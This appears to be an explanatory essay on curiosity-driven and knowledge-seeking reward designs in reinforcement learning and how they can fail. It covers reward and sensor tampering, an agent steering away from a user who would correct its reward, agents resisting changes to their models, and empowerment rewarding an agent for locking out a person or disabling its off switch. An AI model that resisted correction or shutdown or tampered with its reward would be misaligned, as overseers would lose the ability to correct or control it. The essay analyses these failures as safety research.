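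### An exam the agent does not choose

Rewarding an agent for knowledge requires testing its model on some data. If the data come from its own path, the agent can raise its reward by going somewhere easy to predict, or somewhere new if the reward is for error. Lidayan and colleagues suggest testing the model on a fixed set of transitions, each consisting of a situation, an action and the result. Bhaskara and Wang similarly measured error on the learnable half of their grid, but they used that measure to compare agents, not to reward them.

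The suggestion is part of a redesign of the curiosity reward that Pathak and colleagues used in ICM. One potential is a fixed model's error on the current state, which draws the agent to unfamiliar states. The other is the world model's best accuracy so far on the fixed transitions. Lidayan and colleagues tried both in a row of eight states with a task reward at the far end. Near the start, one action moved the agent at random between two states, like a noisy television.

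With a large enough weight on ordinary curiosity, the agent stayed at the television and earned almost no task reward. With the two potentials, it found the task reward sooner than an agent without curiosity and kept collecting it. Each potential also helped on its own.

The test favored the new method, though. The researchers wrote the fixed model by hand, with an error of zero at the start, one in the next three states and three in the last four, so it guided the agent roughly toward the task reward. They also picked the test transitions themselves. The experiment shows that the potentials can stop the television from attracting the agent, but a designer who knows less about the world might not get the same help with exploration.

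An outside exam needs correct answers, and Kim and colleagues pointed out that an agent in an unknown world has none to start with. The designer can collect some in advance, but then the agent is rewarded only for learning what the designer thought to ask about. In the world of four boxes, an agent tested only on the sealed coin has no reason to learn how an unfamiliar switch is wired. An agent with access to the answers could also memorise them without learning anything that applies elsewhere.

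Lidayan and colleagues suggest refreshing the exam from time to time, for example with recent transitions that the model predicted badly. But if the agent has been near a television, the new exam may be full of random pictures. If 90 of 100 questions are about which picture comes next, the agent can earn rewards for learning only on the other ten. If training adds up rewards across refreshes, the agent could also gain by learning slowly, because whatever it masters before a refresh never appears in the exam.

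Asking about the present state of the world creates another shortcut. Suppose the exam asks which side a coin on the table shows. An agent that wrongly believes it shows heads can look and correct its belief, or it can turn the coin to heads. Recorded questions prevent this because the agent can't change the past, but they become outdated when the world changes.

### Caring about the lamp instead of the picture

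Another approach makes knowledge a means instead of the goal. In Hibbard's proposal, the agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes its utility from the states in that model. If its utility depends on a lamp being on, an image of a lit lamp matters only as evidence that the lamp is on.

One of Hibbard's examples shows why such an agent would leave the delusion box alone. The agent can observe a variable, which we can picture as a light that is on or off. The light keeps the same value for four steps, then takes a new one at random. The agent scores a point each time it correctly guesses the next value. If it watches the light, it guesses correctly on three of every four steps and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages 0.875 points per step. If it uses the box to replace what it sees, it can no longer follow the light and averages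 0.5. The fake images don't help because the score depends on the modelled light.

This argument relies on the light being partly random. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without looking, so it has no reason to keep its sensors clear. He gives only two examples and no general proof. The designer also has to describe the goal, such as "John Smith is healthy", before the agent has learned its model. The program must then find something in the model that matches the description, or the agent has no usable goal.

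The utility also has to ignore the state of the agent's own sensors. A utility defined as "whatever the reward sensor shows" is a function of the state of the world, but it favors tampering with the sensor. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an agent has no direct incentive to deceive itself if its utility ignores its sensors.

Letting an agent learn its goal from evidence creates a less obvious loophole, because the agent can tamper with the evidence. Hibbard describes a proposal by Daniel Dewey in which the agent starts with several possible utility functions and learns how much weight to give each. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess program that is two-thirds sure its designers want it to avoid losing and one-third sure they want it to lose. The program can lose on purpose and fix its reward signal at the maximum.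 It then treats the maximum signal as proof that losing was the goal, so it expects a utility of 1 from this plan, compared with 0 for playing on.

Their remedy allows only actions that the agent doesn't expect to shift its beliefs about the goal in a particular direction. Losing then has an expected utility of −1/3, so the program keeps playing. The proof covers a single decision, and they left longer sequences of decisions to later work.

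### Judging plans by the present reward

An agent may also be able to change the program that computes its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this from tampering with the program's inputs, as when a self-driving car finds a bug that makes its GPS show that it has arrived. To prevent changes to the program, the agent can use its current reward function to evaluate every future it imagines. It then sees no reason to rewrite the program to always give the maximum reward, because the current function gives no extra reward for doing so.

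A small grid world illustrates the choices. The agent should collect diamonds, but its reward program mistakenly favors rocks. Walking past the user corrects the mistake. Two other tiles let the agent change the settings itself.

- An ordinary reward-seeker changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward, and collects both.
- An agent that judges plans by its present reward, and foresees that a correction would change its later behavior, avoids the user and collects rocks.
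- An agent that also judges plans by its present reward, but plans as though it would keep following that reward, has no reason to avoid the user or touch the settings. It gets corrected and collects diamonds.

The second agent protects its reward program from repairs as well as accidents. A similar problem arises when the reward program reads the agent's beliefs directly, because training can change how those beliefs are stored. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model stores 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while another stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If training replaces the first model with the second but doesn't update the reward program, the program will reward the opposite behavior. An agent that foresees this may try to keep its current model.

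Such an agent has an incentive to resist learning, even though nobody rewarded it for surprise or certainty. Everitt and colleagues offer two ways to remove this incentive. The designer can update the reward program along with the model, or build the agent to plan as though its model will not change.

### What a corrupted model still defeats

Suppose an agent earns a point for every step at which its model classifies the lamp as on. It considers editing the model so that the lamp always counts as lit. If it judges this plan with its current, accurate model, it predicts that the lamp will stay dark and that the edit will earn nothing.

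Suppose the model is already faulty and represents the lamp as lit whatever the camera shows. Every plan then gets the highest score, including doing nothing, so the agent has no reason to check the lamp or repair the model. Judging plans by the present model protects a good model from deliberate damage but also preserves the effects of earlier damage. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) acknowledges that errors in an agent's model cause errors in any utility computed from it, and that even without serious errors the model is only an approximation.

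The protection also depends on how the agent chooses its actions. A planner can reject the edit in advance, but an agent that learns by trial and error may make the edit by accident, receive points from the altered program and learn to repeat it. Everitt and colleagues prove their results for agents that optimise the objectives described, and leave for future work the incentives that intrinsic rewards create.

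### Curiosity in a dangerous world

An agent that can't profit from ignorance may still do harm to learn. Suppose the only way to see the sealed coin is to break open a machine that people rely on. Information gain gives the agent one bit for breaking the machine and nothing for leaving it alone. The reward works as designed, since the agent learns a fact about the world.

Exploration can also destroy the agent. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study reward-seeking agents that are guaranteed to eventually perform as well as possible from wherever they are, in any world a computer could simulate. They prove that, with probability 1, such an agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its own destruction. For an advanced agent, losing that ability would mean losing most of its abilities.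 The proof assumes that the real world offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever.

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only a limited number of times. In one possible world, the next attempt would bring maximal reward forever.
2. That world looks the same as the real one until the agent makes the attempt, so the agent can't rule it out. To do well in every world, it has to keep trying everything.
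3. If one of those courses of action has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, repetition makes destruction almost certain. With a 1% chance each time, the agent has a 99.3% chance of being destroyed within 500 attempts.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to purely curious agents, because its agents explore to find more reward. But two of the three main example agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss decide how to explore by expected information gain. The knowledge-seeking agent of Orseau and colleagues has some protection, because it avoids a pit where it expects to learn nothing. That helps only if the agent has reason to suspect that the pit is a trap, and it doesn't protect anyone else.

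An agent can instead stop exploring when the likely benefit is too small. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 forever after, but there is an even chance that this time never comes. Trying the second action once at the start raises the expected average reward to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt has an expected value below 0.46, so the agent sticks with the safe action. It may then miss the better action forever.

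Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that hands exploration over to a mentor, such as a human expert, so its exploration is only as safe as the mentor's choices. The more information Mentee expects to gain from exploring, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and relies on the mentor less and less.

### Control over people

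Empowerment creates a different danger, because other people can reduce an agent's influence. Suppose an agent operates the lamp with the two-way switch, but a person in the room reverses its choice one time in four. This has the same effect as the faulty switch described earlier, so the agent's empowerment is 0.19 bits. If the agent locks the person out, its empowerment rises to one bit.

An off switch has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 25% chance that someone will turn the agent off before it sees the result of its action. If that happens, its observation is blank and carries no information about which button it pressed, so the agent's empowerment is 0.75 bits. Disabling the off switch raises this to one bit as well. In both cases the agent may understand its situation perfectly. The formula counts distinguishable results, whether they come from controlling a lamp or overruling a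 person.

### The maximally curious AI

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, he argued that the way to make an AI safe was to make it maximally curious and have it try to understand the universe. He thought such an AI would favor humanity's survival because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied that month that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies seldom benefits the flies. Even if an AI found people fascinating, it might prefer experimenting on them to letting them live as they wish. He also doubted the plan could work at all, because developers don't know how to give an AI a precise goal such as curiosity and be sure the AI has adopted it.

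The formulas support the first objection. Under information gain, people are valuable to the agent only while it has something left to learn about them, and a harmful experiment may teach it more than watching them would. Under prediction error, people would hold its attention for as long as they stayed unpredictable, but a television with enough channels could do the same. Musk's argument holds only if people remain the most interesting thing available and the agent learns more by leaving them free than by confining them. Neither formula guarantees either condition, because neither includes a term for how people fare.
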